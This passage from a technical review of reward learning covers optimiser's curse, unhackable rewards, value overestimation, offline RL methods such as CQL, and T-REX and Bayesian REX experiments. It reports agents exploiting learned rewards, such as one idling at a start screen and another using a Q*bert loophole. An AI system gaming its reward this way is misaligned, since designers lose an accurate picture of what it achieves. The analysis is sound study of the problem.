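
The following example shows how a small average error can lead to a bad policy. An agent chooses one of three states once and receives that state's reward.

| State | True reward | Learned reward | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 49.5% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 49.5% |
| C | −5 | 5 | 1% |

The learned reward is right for 99% of the data and off by 10 for the rest, so its average error is 0.1. The optimiser always picks C because C has the highest learned reward, 5. The predicted return is therefore 5, but the true return is −5. The best choice is A, with a true return of 1, so the regret is 6.

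The network doesn't underrate A. The difference in prediction is 1 − 5 = −4, and the overrating of C is 10, so the regret is again 6. The chosen policy only visits a state that supplies 1% of the data, so its ratio is 100. Multiplying this by the average error of 0.1 gives 10, the amount by which the network overrates C. If the agent made the same choice at every step with a discount factor of 0.99, all these returns would be 100 times larger and the regret would be 600.

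An agent that chose the three states in the same proportions as the data would have a gap of only 0.1. Optimisation makes the gap 100 times larger without changing the reward network. The optimiser chose C because the network overrates it, so the chosen policy isn't a random sample from the possible policies.

The data cover the best policy well. Always choosing A gives a ratio of about 2, since A makes up nearly half the data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes coverage of the best policy from the much stronger requirement that the data cover every policy. Recordings of an expert meet the weaker requirement, with a ratio close to 1. But an optimiser that maximises the learned reward without allowing for its errors also needs coverage of the policy it ends up with. Since nobody knows that policy in advance, the data have to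 cover every policy to be safe. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) points out that the ratio then depends on every state that any policy can reach, and therefore on the environment's dynamics as well as the data.

A similar problem arises when the reward is learned from people's comparisons of options. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case in which labellers compare one pair of actions many times and another pair only once. With probability at least 0.13, the fitted reward is higher for the wrong action, and choosing that action loses 1 unit of reward. Comparing the first pair more often doesn't remove this risk. If the optimiser instead uses a deliberately low estimate of each reward, its expected loss shrinks towards zero as those comparisons increase.

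Visit ratios can make coverage look worse than it is because they ignore generalisation. If a network can represent only rewards proportional to the number of bricks broken, ordinary play is enough to determine the reward for tunnelling. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a definition of coverage for rewards learned from preferences that accounts for generalisation. For each reward the model can represent, it takes the amount by which that reward underrates a policy relative to a baseline and divides it by the reward's typical error on the comparison data. The coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios. It can be small even for a policy that produces outputs absent from the data, as long as no reward the model can represent fits the data well but is badly wrong about those outputs. Researchers have no reliable way to confirm this for a large neural network.

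### Why overrating is more dangerous than underrating

Overrating a policy tends to do more harm than underrating one, although the two errors look symmetric in the split above. Optimisation favours policies that the network overrates, but if the network underrates a good policy, the optimiser can often find a substitute.

Suppose the agent can also choose a state D, whose true and learned rewards are both 0.9, and that the network predicts C's reward correctly but underestimates A's by 10. The optimiser picks D, and the regret is only 0.1. If the network instead overestimates C's reward by 10, as in the original example, the optimiser still picks C even with D available, and the regret is 6.

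Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general bound that reflects this difference. It applies to any choice that maximises an estimate instead of the real objective. For policies it reads

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \min_\pi \Big( [J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)] + [J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)] \Big) + \max_\pi \Big( \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) \Big).$$

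The minimum is small if there is at least one good policy that the network doesn't underrate much, but the maximum is small only if the network doesn't overrate any policy much. Expert demonstrations can make the minimum small but do little to reduce the maximum, so an optimiser can perform badly even with almost unlimited recordings of a near-optimal policy.

The more policies there are, the more likely the network is to badly overrate at least one. For example, one policy might have a true return of 2 and a thousand others a true return of 0. If each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest prediction among the thousand will average about 3.2. The optimiser will therefore usually pick one of them, even though the network doesn't overrate policies on average. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

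Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks resemble this example, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and there is never enough data to evaluate most of them. They expect a naive optimiser to do nearly as badly in practice as their bound allows. That seems too pessimistic for learned rewards in general. The errors of different policies aren't independent, because policies that visit the same states share errors. A network may also be right about states it has never seen. The policies trained on ranked Atari recordings mostly outscored the best recording, which would be surprising if the worst case were typical.

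Large errors can also be harmless, as long as the best policy still ranks first. If the network gives C a reward of −15 instead of −5, it is off by 10, but the optimiser still picks A. If it gives C the correct reward but gives A a reward of 11, the average error on the data is 4.95, nearly 50 times as large as in the original example, but the regret is zero.

Overrating a bad state does no harm either until its predicted return exceeds that of the best alternative. If the learned reward for C is 0.9, the network overrates C by 5.9, but the regret is zero. At 1.1 the regret is 6, and it stays at 6 for any larger error, so the size of an error is a poor predictor of the regret.

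### Rewards that can never be hacked

An inaccurate learned reward is still safe, or unhackable, if no increase in predicted return ever lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable rewards, described earlier for the set of all policies, holds for any set that is rich enough. The learned and true rewards must rank every policy in the set in the same order, unless one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives all the policies the same return.

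The set is rich enough if it contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy that results from sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, that every state is reachable, and that the expected reward depends only on the current state and action. The theorem doesn't otherwise depend on how the environment works.

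The three states show why the theorem holds. Let the agent choose A, B and C with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Its true return is $p_A - 5p_C$. Suppose the network's only error is to give C a reward of −4.9 instead of −5, so that the predicted return is $p_A - 4.9p_C$. Always choosing B gives a return of zero under both rewards. A policy that chooses A 49.5% of the time, C 10% of the time and B the rest of the time has a predicted return of +0.005 and a true return of −0.005. Switching to it from B raises the predicted return and lowers the true one, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

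On a map of all possible policies, those with equal true return lie on a straight line, and so do those with equal predicted return. If the two lines through a policy have different slopes, some of the policies between them are better than that policy under one reward and worse under the other. The lines have the same slope everywhere only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or in opposite orders, and if the orders are opposite, raising the predicted return lowers the true return.

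The same argument works in larger environments because the return is always a sum of rewards weighted by visits. Skalse and colleagues prove that small changes to the action probabilities can shift the visits in every direction, so the agent can always reach the policies that lie between the lines. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem from gradients instead. If some small change to the policy increases one return and decreases the other, the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

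It doesn't help to consider only policies whose predicted return is within a fixed distance of the maximum, or only those that almost always take one particular action. Skalse and colleagues show that both sets still contain an open set.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes unhackability as a very restrictive condition. The reward in the example with −4.9, for instance, is hackable, yet an optimiser that succeeds will choose A and have no regret. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition also counts policies with a low predicted return and a high true return, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.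 Simple policies of this kind are more worrying, because an agent may find one early in training. The designer may then trust the learned reward and see the true return fall as training continues.

### What a smaller set of policies changes

If the agent must choose A, B or C without mixing them, the reward with −4.9 for C becomes unhackable because it ranks the three choices correctly. The reward with +5 for C is still hackable.

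Suppose the cleaning robot from earlier, whose owner values all three rooms equally, is now rewarded for cleaning the bedroom as well as the attic. Skalse and colleagues find that this reward is unhackable if the robot can only either clean a room or not. It becomes hackable if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. For example, cleaning only the attic, half the time, has a higher predicted return than cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time, though the owner would much prefer the second policy.

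Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe if the differences are small enough. Suppose the learned reward counts each room as 1. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5 together.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, every true reward forms an unhackable pair with at least one other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They find this other reward by gradually turning the true reward into its opposite and stopping when two policies with different returns first become tied. The new reward no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

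*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small oversight in this result, which requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. For instance, if the set contains only "always A", "always B" and an even mixture of the two, the mixture's return is exactly halfway between the other two under every reward. Any reward that ties two of the policies therefore ties all three and is trivial. The paper also shows that the result has no counterpart for learned simulators. Even with finitely many policies, there may be no inaccurate simulator that is informative and never reverses the order of two policies.

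The finite result is of limited practical use because it proves only that a safe reward exists, and training may well produce a different one. Neither theorem necessarily applies to policies represented by neural networks. A network can represent infinitely many policies, but it has far fewer parameters than Breakout has possible screens, so those policies need not include an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets without an open set have non-trivial unhackable reward pairs and others don't.

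A designer can also require only that the learned reward be safe, which Laidlaw and colleagues define to mean that optimising it produces a policy at least as good as some reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method for correcting a faulty reward can meet this condition. The corrected reward may still rank many pairs of policies wrongly.

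Keeping the policy close to the data limits the damage even when reversals remain. Suppose the agent in the original example may choose C at most 2% of the time. The set of allowed policies still contains an open set, and the learned reward of 5 for C is still hackable. The optimised policy chooses C 2% of the time and A otherwise, for a predicted return of 1.08 and a true return of 0.88. Because C is only twice as common under this policy as in the data, the predicted return exceeds the true return by 0.2 instead of 10. The regret falls from 6 to 0.12.

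## What error does the value network add?

So far, we have assumed that the optimiser can compare policies by their exact predicted returns. In practice, it usually estimates these returns with a value network trained on the learned rewards, as Ibarz and colleagues did in their Atari experiments. These estimates can be badly wrong even if the learned reward is perfect.

Let $Q^\pi_r(s,a)$ be the discounted true return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. Let $Q^\pi_{\hat r}(s,a)$ be the same quantity with learned rewards, and let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the value network's estimate. With all three on a common scale, the total error is

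$$\hat Q - Q^\pi_r = \underbrace{\hat Q - Q^\pi_{\hat r}}_{\text{value error}} + \underbrace{Q^\pi_{\hat r} - Q^\pi_r}_{\text{reward error}}.$$

Suppose the value network estimates a return of 60 points at the start of a Breakout game, and the policy then collects 45 points of learned reward and 20 points of true reward. The value error is 15, the reward error is 25 and the total error is 40. The two errors can also cancel. If the value network had estimated 20 points, the value error would have been −25 and the total error zero, even though the reward error was still 25.

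### How a maximum turns noise into bias

Q-learning is a standard way to train a value network. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the target

$$y = \hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a').$$

The second term is the network's own estimate of the highest return available from the next state, so any error in that estimate carries over into the estimated value of the earlier action.

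The optimiser's curse makes this maximum too high on average, and *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) calculates by how much. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the network's estimates have independent errors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The ten errors divide this interval of width 2 into eleven gaps with an average width of 2/11. The largest error, which is the overestimate, is therefore on average 2/11 below 1, or about 0.82. For $n$ equally good actions with errors distributed in the same way between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the average overestimate is $\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$.

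With a discount factor of 0.99, the update adds 0.81 to the value of the action that led to this state. If the state before it also has ten equally good actions with fresh errors, the overestimate grows to 0.99 × (0.81 + 0.82), or about 1.61. Over a long chain of such states, the overestimate approaches 81.

The bias is largest when all the actions are equally good. It disappears if the best action is better than the others by more than the errors can offset. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expect more overestimation in navigation, where many small movements are about equally useful, than in board games, where few moves are good.

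They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal worth 1 point. In one version, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no correct value could be above 1. With their most successful type of approximator, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98, the highest they tried. A discount factor close to 1 makes the values of neighbouring positions nearly equal, so even small errors can reverse their order.

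*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it. An action that looks good only because of an error in the first set then usually gets a more realistic value from the second. The method sometimes underestimates action values instead. Proximal policy optimisation, which Brown and colleagues used for their Atari policies, doesn't take a maximum over estimated action values, so it largely avoids the overestimation this causes.

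### Actions that nobody recorded

If an agent can practise, overestimation partly corrects itself. The agent tries the overrated action, receives less reward than the value network estimated, and lowers the estimate. But practice can be expensive or dangerous, as with a real robot, so the designer may instead use the reward network to label a fixed set of recordings and train the policy only on those. This is called offline or batch reinforcement learning.

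When training uses only recordings, the reward network only has to score steps in them, but the value network also has to evaluate actions they don't contain. An Atari joystick allows 18 moves, and a demonstrator makes only one at any moment. The update takes the maximum over all 18, so it relies on up to 17 estimates that the recordings don't support. If one of these is too high, it raises the target, and training collects no new data that could correct the error.

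Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They tested it using DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. DDPG trains a policy network to choose the actions that its value network rates highest. They used the simulator's own reward, so there was no reward error.

In the first experiment, an agent learned from a million steps collected by another DDPG agent, which added a lot of random noise to its actions to make the data varied. In the second, two agents trained side by side on the same data, but only one acted in the simulator. In the third, the agent learned from a million steps collected by a trained expert.

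The agent without access to the simulator did much worse than the one that collected the data in all three experiments. In the side-by-side experiment, this happened in every run, although both agents used the same algorithm and data. The agent trained on expert data soon began to choose actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Recordings of an expert are a poor basis for ordinary value learning because they contain little evidence about what happens after a bad action.

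A small extrapolation error can grow without limit. Suppose the recorded action leads back to the same state with a reward of zero, and the network always rates some unrecorded action there 10% higher. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of updates multiplies the recorded action's value by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089. An initial estimate of 1 grows to about 5,000 after 100 rounds, although the correct value is zero. An agent that could try the unrecorded action would soon discover the mistake.

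Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second network to propose actions similar to the recorded ones and chooses among them. In the three experiments, it matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data. It also did much better than a noisy demonstrator that took random actions 30% of the time, though copying the expert worked best when the data came from an expert. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2019 follow-up, found that when all the data came from a single policy, even algorithms designed for fixed data did not outperform that policy.

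### Deliberately low estimates

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change how the value network is trained instead of restricting the actions. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the training loss that lowers the estimated values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. They prove that, under certain conditions, giving this term enough weight keeps the policy's average estimated value at or below its actual value in the recorded states.

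"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" measures the value network's error on three Hopper datasets by subtracting each policy's actual discounted return from its estimated value. It compares conservative Q-learning (CQL) with BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data, and with a common safeguard that trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate.

| Source of the data | CQL | BEAR | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
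|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mediocre policy | −7.48 | 4.32 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |
| A mediocre policy and an expert | −43.20 | 65.93 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| A mixture of policies | −10.93 | 1,399.46 | 15 million | 2,470 |

Taking the lowest of several estimates helps little here, probably because the networks learn from the same data and tend to make similar mistakes about actions missing from it. CQL's estimates are too low in all three cases, but its errors are far smaller than most of the other methods' overestimates. A simpler version of CQL, which lowers values without raising those of recorded actions, underestimates much more, by 151.36 in the second case.

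The policies improved too. On expert data from three simulated walking robots, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, scored −1.9, 0.7 and −0.3, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. CQL scored 104.8, 109.9 and 153.9. Copying the expert scored 107.0, 109.0 and 125.7, so value learning had a clear advantage on only one of the three robots. The advantage was much larger when the data mixed expert and random behaviour, where copying the data scored between 0.7 and 10.1 and CQL between 91.1 and 110.5.

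CQL also outscored two earlier methods in Breakout, with the game score as the reward. Using 1% of the steps that another agent had recorded during its training, CQL scored 61.1 points, compared with 11.0 for the better of the two earlier methods. With 10% of the steps, it scored 269.3, compared with 151.2.

### What has changed since

Overestimation is still a central problem in offline learning. *SMAC* (2026) describes errors in value estimates as the main problem that offline methods address. Most of these methods keep the policy close to the data, restrict the actions used in the target, or lower the values of unrecorded actions. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the actions used in the target by choosing ones whose values are less uncertain.

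*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports value errors at several correction strengths on two datasets from a simulated two-legged walker. The error was large without correction and shrank as the correction became stronger, but it grew again when the correction was too strong, probably because the network had begun to underestimate values.

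Value error has causes other than missing actions. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) used data that covered the possible states and actions evenly, and still found that errors built up over long tasks when each target combined a single recorded reward with the network's estimate of the rest. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. A target can instead add up several recorded rewards before using the network's estimate, so that errors pass through fewer estimates. In a task of 1,000 steps, using 50 rewards per target reduces the chain from 1,000 estimates to 20.

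Shorter chains have a drawback, however. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data from a simple, deterministic environment. This could happen if the consequences of a choice appear only after the segment ends.

Some reported errors are hard to interpret because researchers compare the value estimates with the return of a different policy. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compares them with the average return in the recordings, which is −1.36. CQL's estimates were closest to this average, and those of an older method, neural fitted Q-iteration, were far above it. The average is the return of the policy that collected the data. If the new policy is better, a correct estimate should be higher than −1.36, so a high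 estimate could reflect overestimation, a better policy or both.

### Telling the two errors apart

The value error can be measured without knowing the true reward, by running the trained policy many times and comparing the average discounted sum of learned rewards with the value network's estimate for the same starting states. With a discount factor of 0.99, runs of 500 decisions are usually long enough, because any later reward counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison and notes that overestimation is easiest to see at the start of an episode, where errors from later states have accumulated.

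The remaining error is the reward error, the difference between the learned and true rewards collected on those runs, so measuring it requires the true reward. In the Breakout example at the start of this section, the runs would yield 45 points of learned reward, which splits the total error of 40 into 15 and 25. If the value estimate is high but the runs collect little learned reward, the agent has failed to maximise the learned reward and isn't exploiting the reward network.

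Running the policy requires the real environment or a good simulator, which an offline learner may not have. The recordings alone can't replace these runs, because they show what happened under a different policy.

Researchers can also train the same algorithm twice on the same recordings, once with learned rewards and once with true ones. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) does this with rewards learned from 100 to 500 pairs of ranked trajectories. The difference in true return between the resulting policies shows how much the learned reward reduces performance in practice. This difference doesn't isolate reward error, because changing the rewards also changes the value network's targets, and therefore its errors.

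Theoretical work on rewards learned from preferences also accounts for the two separately. The regret bound in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has a term for the learned reward. This term measures how much more the reward underrates a comparison policy than it does the policy that produced the data. If it underrates both policies by 5 points, the errors cancel. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly separates the error in the estimated reward from the errors that arise during optimisation.

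Conservative value estimates don't remove the reward error. CQL's guarantee applies to the rewards in the data, whether true or learned, so with learned rewards it limits overestimation of the predicted return, not of the true return. In the earlier example with three states, the learned reward for state C is 5 and the true reward is −5. An estimate of 4.5 for C is below the predicted return but still 9.5 above the true one.

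More interaction with the environment reduces the value error, though not always immediately. According to *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026), agents trained offline usually perform much worse when they start interacting, because the new experience differs from the recordings. If the reward network is frozen, the reward error remains however much the agent interacts, because every visit to C returns the same learned reward of 5.

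Correcting the value network can make the policy worse. Suppose the network initially estimates the return from C at 0.5 and correctly estimates the return from A at 1. The agent chooses A and gets a true return of 1. After the agent has tried C a few times, the estimate for C rises to 5, which is correct under the learned reward. The agent then switches to C, and its true return falls to −5.

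## Do predicted returns track true returns beyond the demonstrations?

How often a learned reward misjudges good play depends on what the network has learned from the recordings, so the bounds above don't determine it. Researchers can test a learned reward in games with a hidden score. They run the reward network on playthroughs better than any in its training data, add up the predicted rewards for each one and plot the totals against the scores. If the points lie close to a rising line, predicted returns track true returns on those playthroughs.

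### Eight Atari games

Brown and colleagues made such plots for T-REX. The network learned from pairs of excerpts, each 50 to 100 observations long. The excerpt from the higher-ranked recording always counted as better, even if little happened in it. It also never started earlier in the game than the other excerpt, which encourages the network to give higher rewards as a game progresses. In the racing game Enduro, policies trained on rewards learned from short excerpts scored zero, so the researchers instead trained the network on pairs of full-length recordings with some frames removed.

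The table lists the best demonstration's score, the trained policy's average score, and the researchers' written assessment of the plot. They give no correlation coefficients.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX policy | Predicted against true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | Accurate |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | Accurate |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | Accurate |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | Accurate |
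| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | Accurate |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | Weaker |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | Weaker |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Weaker |

These scores come from the best of three training runs. Picking the best run requires the true score, so a designer without it should expect somewhat worse results.

In the five games with accurate plots, the network seems to generalise to better play than it saw in the demonstrations. In Space Invaders, for example, the screen with the highest predicted reward shows every alien destroyed, which never happened in the demonstrations.

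Results varied widely across the other three games. In Pong, the network learned to predict higher returns for long games that neither side clearly wins. The policy still beat the best demonstration, because a narrow loss scores higher than the heavy losses in most of the demonstrations. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the policy scored zero, while a policy that copied the demonstrations scored 2,167.

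In Q\*bert, a snake called Coily chases the player around a pyramid. The policy found a way to lure Coily off the edge repeatedly, earning points each time. The demonstrations don't contain this trick, and the learned reward tracked the score poorly, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. A weak correlation between predicted and true returns therefore doesn't guarantee a bad policy.

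T-REX had similarly mixed results with recordings of novice human players. It beat the best human recording in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best recording scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best scored 1,360. Both are maze games, like Hero.

### Walking robots and rankings made from noise

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on three simulated robots that must move forward as fast as possible. They ranked recordings from early in an agent's training and grouped them into overlapping sets of increasing quality. For the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah, the policy trained on each set travelled further than the best demonstration in that set. With the worst set for Hopper, the policy travelled 15.1 units, compared with 3.7 for the best demonstration. This was close to the 15.9 units travelled by an agent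 trained on the true reward.

The four-legged Ant did much worse. With the better of its two sets of demonstrations, the policy travelled 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration and 182.2 for an agent trained on the true reward. The researchers blame the weaker correlation in Ant's plot. But each robot's plot uses its worst set of demonstrations, and with that set the Ant policy beat its best demonstration, travelling 4.9 units to the demonstration's 1.6, so the plot is rather indirect evidence about the run that failed.

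T-REX needs someone to rank the recordings, whereas D-REX, which Brown and colleagues proposed alongside their bound on outperforming a demonstrator, generates its own rankings. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones. For Atari, the shares were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 playthroughs at each level. D-REX ranks playthroughs with a smaller share of random actions higher and trains a reward network on these rankings, as T-REX does.

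This assumes that performance falls as noise increases. It did fall almost steadily in the two robot tasks and seven Atari games checked, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) doubts that this would hold in more complex domains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) objects to the ranking objective itself, giving a single-decision counterexample that applies to both T-REX and D-REX because they share that objective.

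To test D-REX beyond its demonstrations, the researchers used playthroughs by agents that had trained for longer on the true reward. They report a relatively strong correlation between predicted and true returns on most tasks. D-REX's policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Beam Rider, the policy scored 7,220 and the best demonstration 2,216. The exception was again Pong, where the policy scored −9.5 and the best demonstration 14. In Q\*bert, the policy scored 22,544 by using a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

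### How far survival alone goes

In many Atari games, better players also last longer, so a policy could do well without any information about how the game awards points. Brown and colleagues tested this directly in the D-REX experiments by training agents on a reward of 1 for every step, whatever was on the screen.

Agents trained with a constant reward for survival scored 5,584 points in Beam Rider, 17,074 in Q\*bert and 69 in Breakout, beating the best demonstration in each game. In Beam Rider they also beat the T-REX policy, which scored 3,336 after the same amount of training. But D-REX outscored the constant reward in six of the seven games, and agents trained with the constant reward scored only 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest. The learned rewards therefore contain more than a bonus for survival, but a high score in Beam Rider or Q\*bert is poor evidence of this.

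An experiment with human rankings supports the same conclusion. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of the T-REX demonstrations and picked the better one. In Beam Rider, their majority choices agreed with the true scores only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The policy trained from those choices still scored 3,457, slightly more than with correct rankings. In Q\*bert, the choices agreed with the true scores 76% of the time, and the policy scored 66,082, about twice as much as with correct rankings.

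Part of the survival bonus comes from the sigmoid that T-REX and D-REX apply to the network's outputs before passing them to the policy as rewards. The sigmoid makes every reward positive, so every extra step raises the policy's return. Suppose the network outputs 5 for each of 10 steps in a short game and −1 for each of 100 steps in a long one. The short game then has the higher predicted return, 50 compared with −100. After the sigmoid, the steps are worth about 0.993 and 0.269, so the returns become 9.9 and 26.9, and training favours the long game.

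D-REX agents sometimes took this to its conclusion, sitting at the start screen and collecting small rewards instead of playing. The researchers fixed the problem by adding four recordings of a player who does nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the games into the reward. (Adversarial imitation, which updates the reward during training, can have a survival bias too.)

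### Sampling many rewards that fit

T-REX and D-REX train a policy on one learned reward, even though many others fit the same ranking. Bayesian REX, introduced by Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, samples many of these rewards and looks at how much their predictions differ.

The method first trains a network to compress each screen $s$ into 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. Some of the training uses the rankings, and the rest uses tasks that need none, such as working out which joystick move came between two screens. The researchers then freeze the network and define the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. The predicted return of a recording $\tau$ is

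$$\hat G(\tau) = \sum_{s\in\tau} w^\top \phi(s) = w^\top \Phi_\tau,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $\Phi_\tau$ is the sum of $\phi(s)$ over the recording. Since $\Phi_\tau$ doesn't depend on the weights, the computer calculates it once per recording and can then test a new reward very cheaply.

To sample rewards, the algorithm starts from random weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change, using the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate how probable the new weights make the whole ranking. If the ranking becomes more probable, the algorithm accepts the change. If the ranking becomes half as probable, it accepts the change half the time. Over many steps, weights that make the ranking more probable turn up more often. Generating 100,000 samples takes about five minutes on a laptop, whereas the older Bayesian method would need more than ten hours of training on a graphics card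 for a single sample.

To evaluate a policy, the researchers run it 100 times, average $\Phi_\tau$ over the runs and multiply the result by each sampled set of reward weights, which gives one predicted return per set. They report the mean of these returns and the 5th percentile, the value that 95% of them exceed. Because the runs are averaged first, the spread reflects uncertainty about the reward rather than luck in the game. They also scale every set of weights to the same length so that the predicted returns of different policies under the same samples are comparable.

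### A player that does nothing

The researchers tested the method on four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of an agent's training on the real score. They added a fifth that never touches the joystick. These are the results for Beam Rider, a game of shooting enemy ships:

| Policy | Score | Steps | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480.6 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
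| B | 703.4 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| C | 1,828.5 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
| D | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |

Both predictions rank the four trained policies correctly. But the policy that does nothing has the highest mean predicted return despite scoring 0. It stays alive until the game software times out after nearly 100,000 steps.

The cause is a small positive reward at every step. Dividing the mean predicted return by the number of steps gives about 0.019 per step for policy D and 0.001 for doing nothing. The learned reward per step is 19 times higher for D, but the game lasts 34 times as long when the policy does nothing, so doing nothing has the higher predicted return.

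A constant reward for every step fits the demonstrations well because Bayesian REX compares whole recordings, and the better ones tend to be longer. A reward of 0.01 per step would rank policies A to D correctly, with returns of about 13.7, 14.1, 23.9 and 29.7, but a policy that does nothing would get about 1,000.

The 5th percentile is a useful warning in this case. Some of the sampled rewards for a step of doing nothing are slightly positive and others are slightly negative, and over 100,000 steps these small differences add up to a huge one. At the 5th percentile, each step lowers the predicted return by about 0.016.

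Results from other games support this explanation. Doing nothing also prolongs the game in Breakout and Seaquest, and there too it has a higher mean predicted return than policy D. In Space Invaders, a player who does nothing is shot after about 500 steps, and in Enduro the car loses the race. In both games, doing nothing has the lowest mean predicted return of the policies tested.

Episode length also distorted predicted returns in Space Invaders, where one of the researchers recorded different styles of play. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored 0 but lasted 938 steps, and its mean predicted return was 83.0. Shooting at every other column of aliens scored 315 but lasted only 728 steps, and its mean predicted return was 56.2. When the researchers considered only the first 600 steps of each recording, shooting had the higher predicted return, at 34.6 compared with 32.4 for hiding.

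### When the low estimate is wrong

The 5th percentile does not always expose bad policies, and the Breakout results show why rejecting every policy with a low one would be a mistake. For this game, the researchers added a policy trained on the single most probable reward. The inactive policy never releases the ball. After seeing the results, the researchers ranked one playthrough by the trained policy above the 12 demonstrations and one by the inactive policy below them, then sampled the rewards again.

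| Policy | Score | Mean, before | 5th percentile, before | Mean, after | 5th percentile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on learned reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the new rankings, the 5th percentile of predicted return was −370.2 for the policy that scored 401 and 1.0 for the one that scored 0. A cautious designer choosing by the 5th percentile would have rejected by far the best policy in favour of one that never starts playing. Ranking by the mean put these two in the right order, but it also put the inactive policy above policy D.

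Brown and colleagues suggest that the good policy looked risky because it was unfamiliar. The best demonstration scored only 32 points and none reached the top layers of bricks, so the ranking was compatible with rewards that penalise hitting those bricks. A low 5th percentile means that the sampled rewards assign a policy very different returns, which can happen as easily with excellent play as with an exploit.

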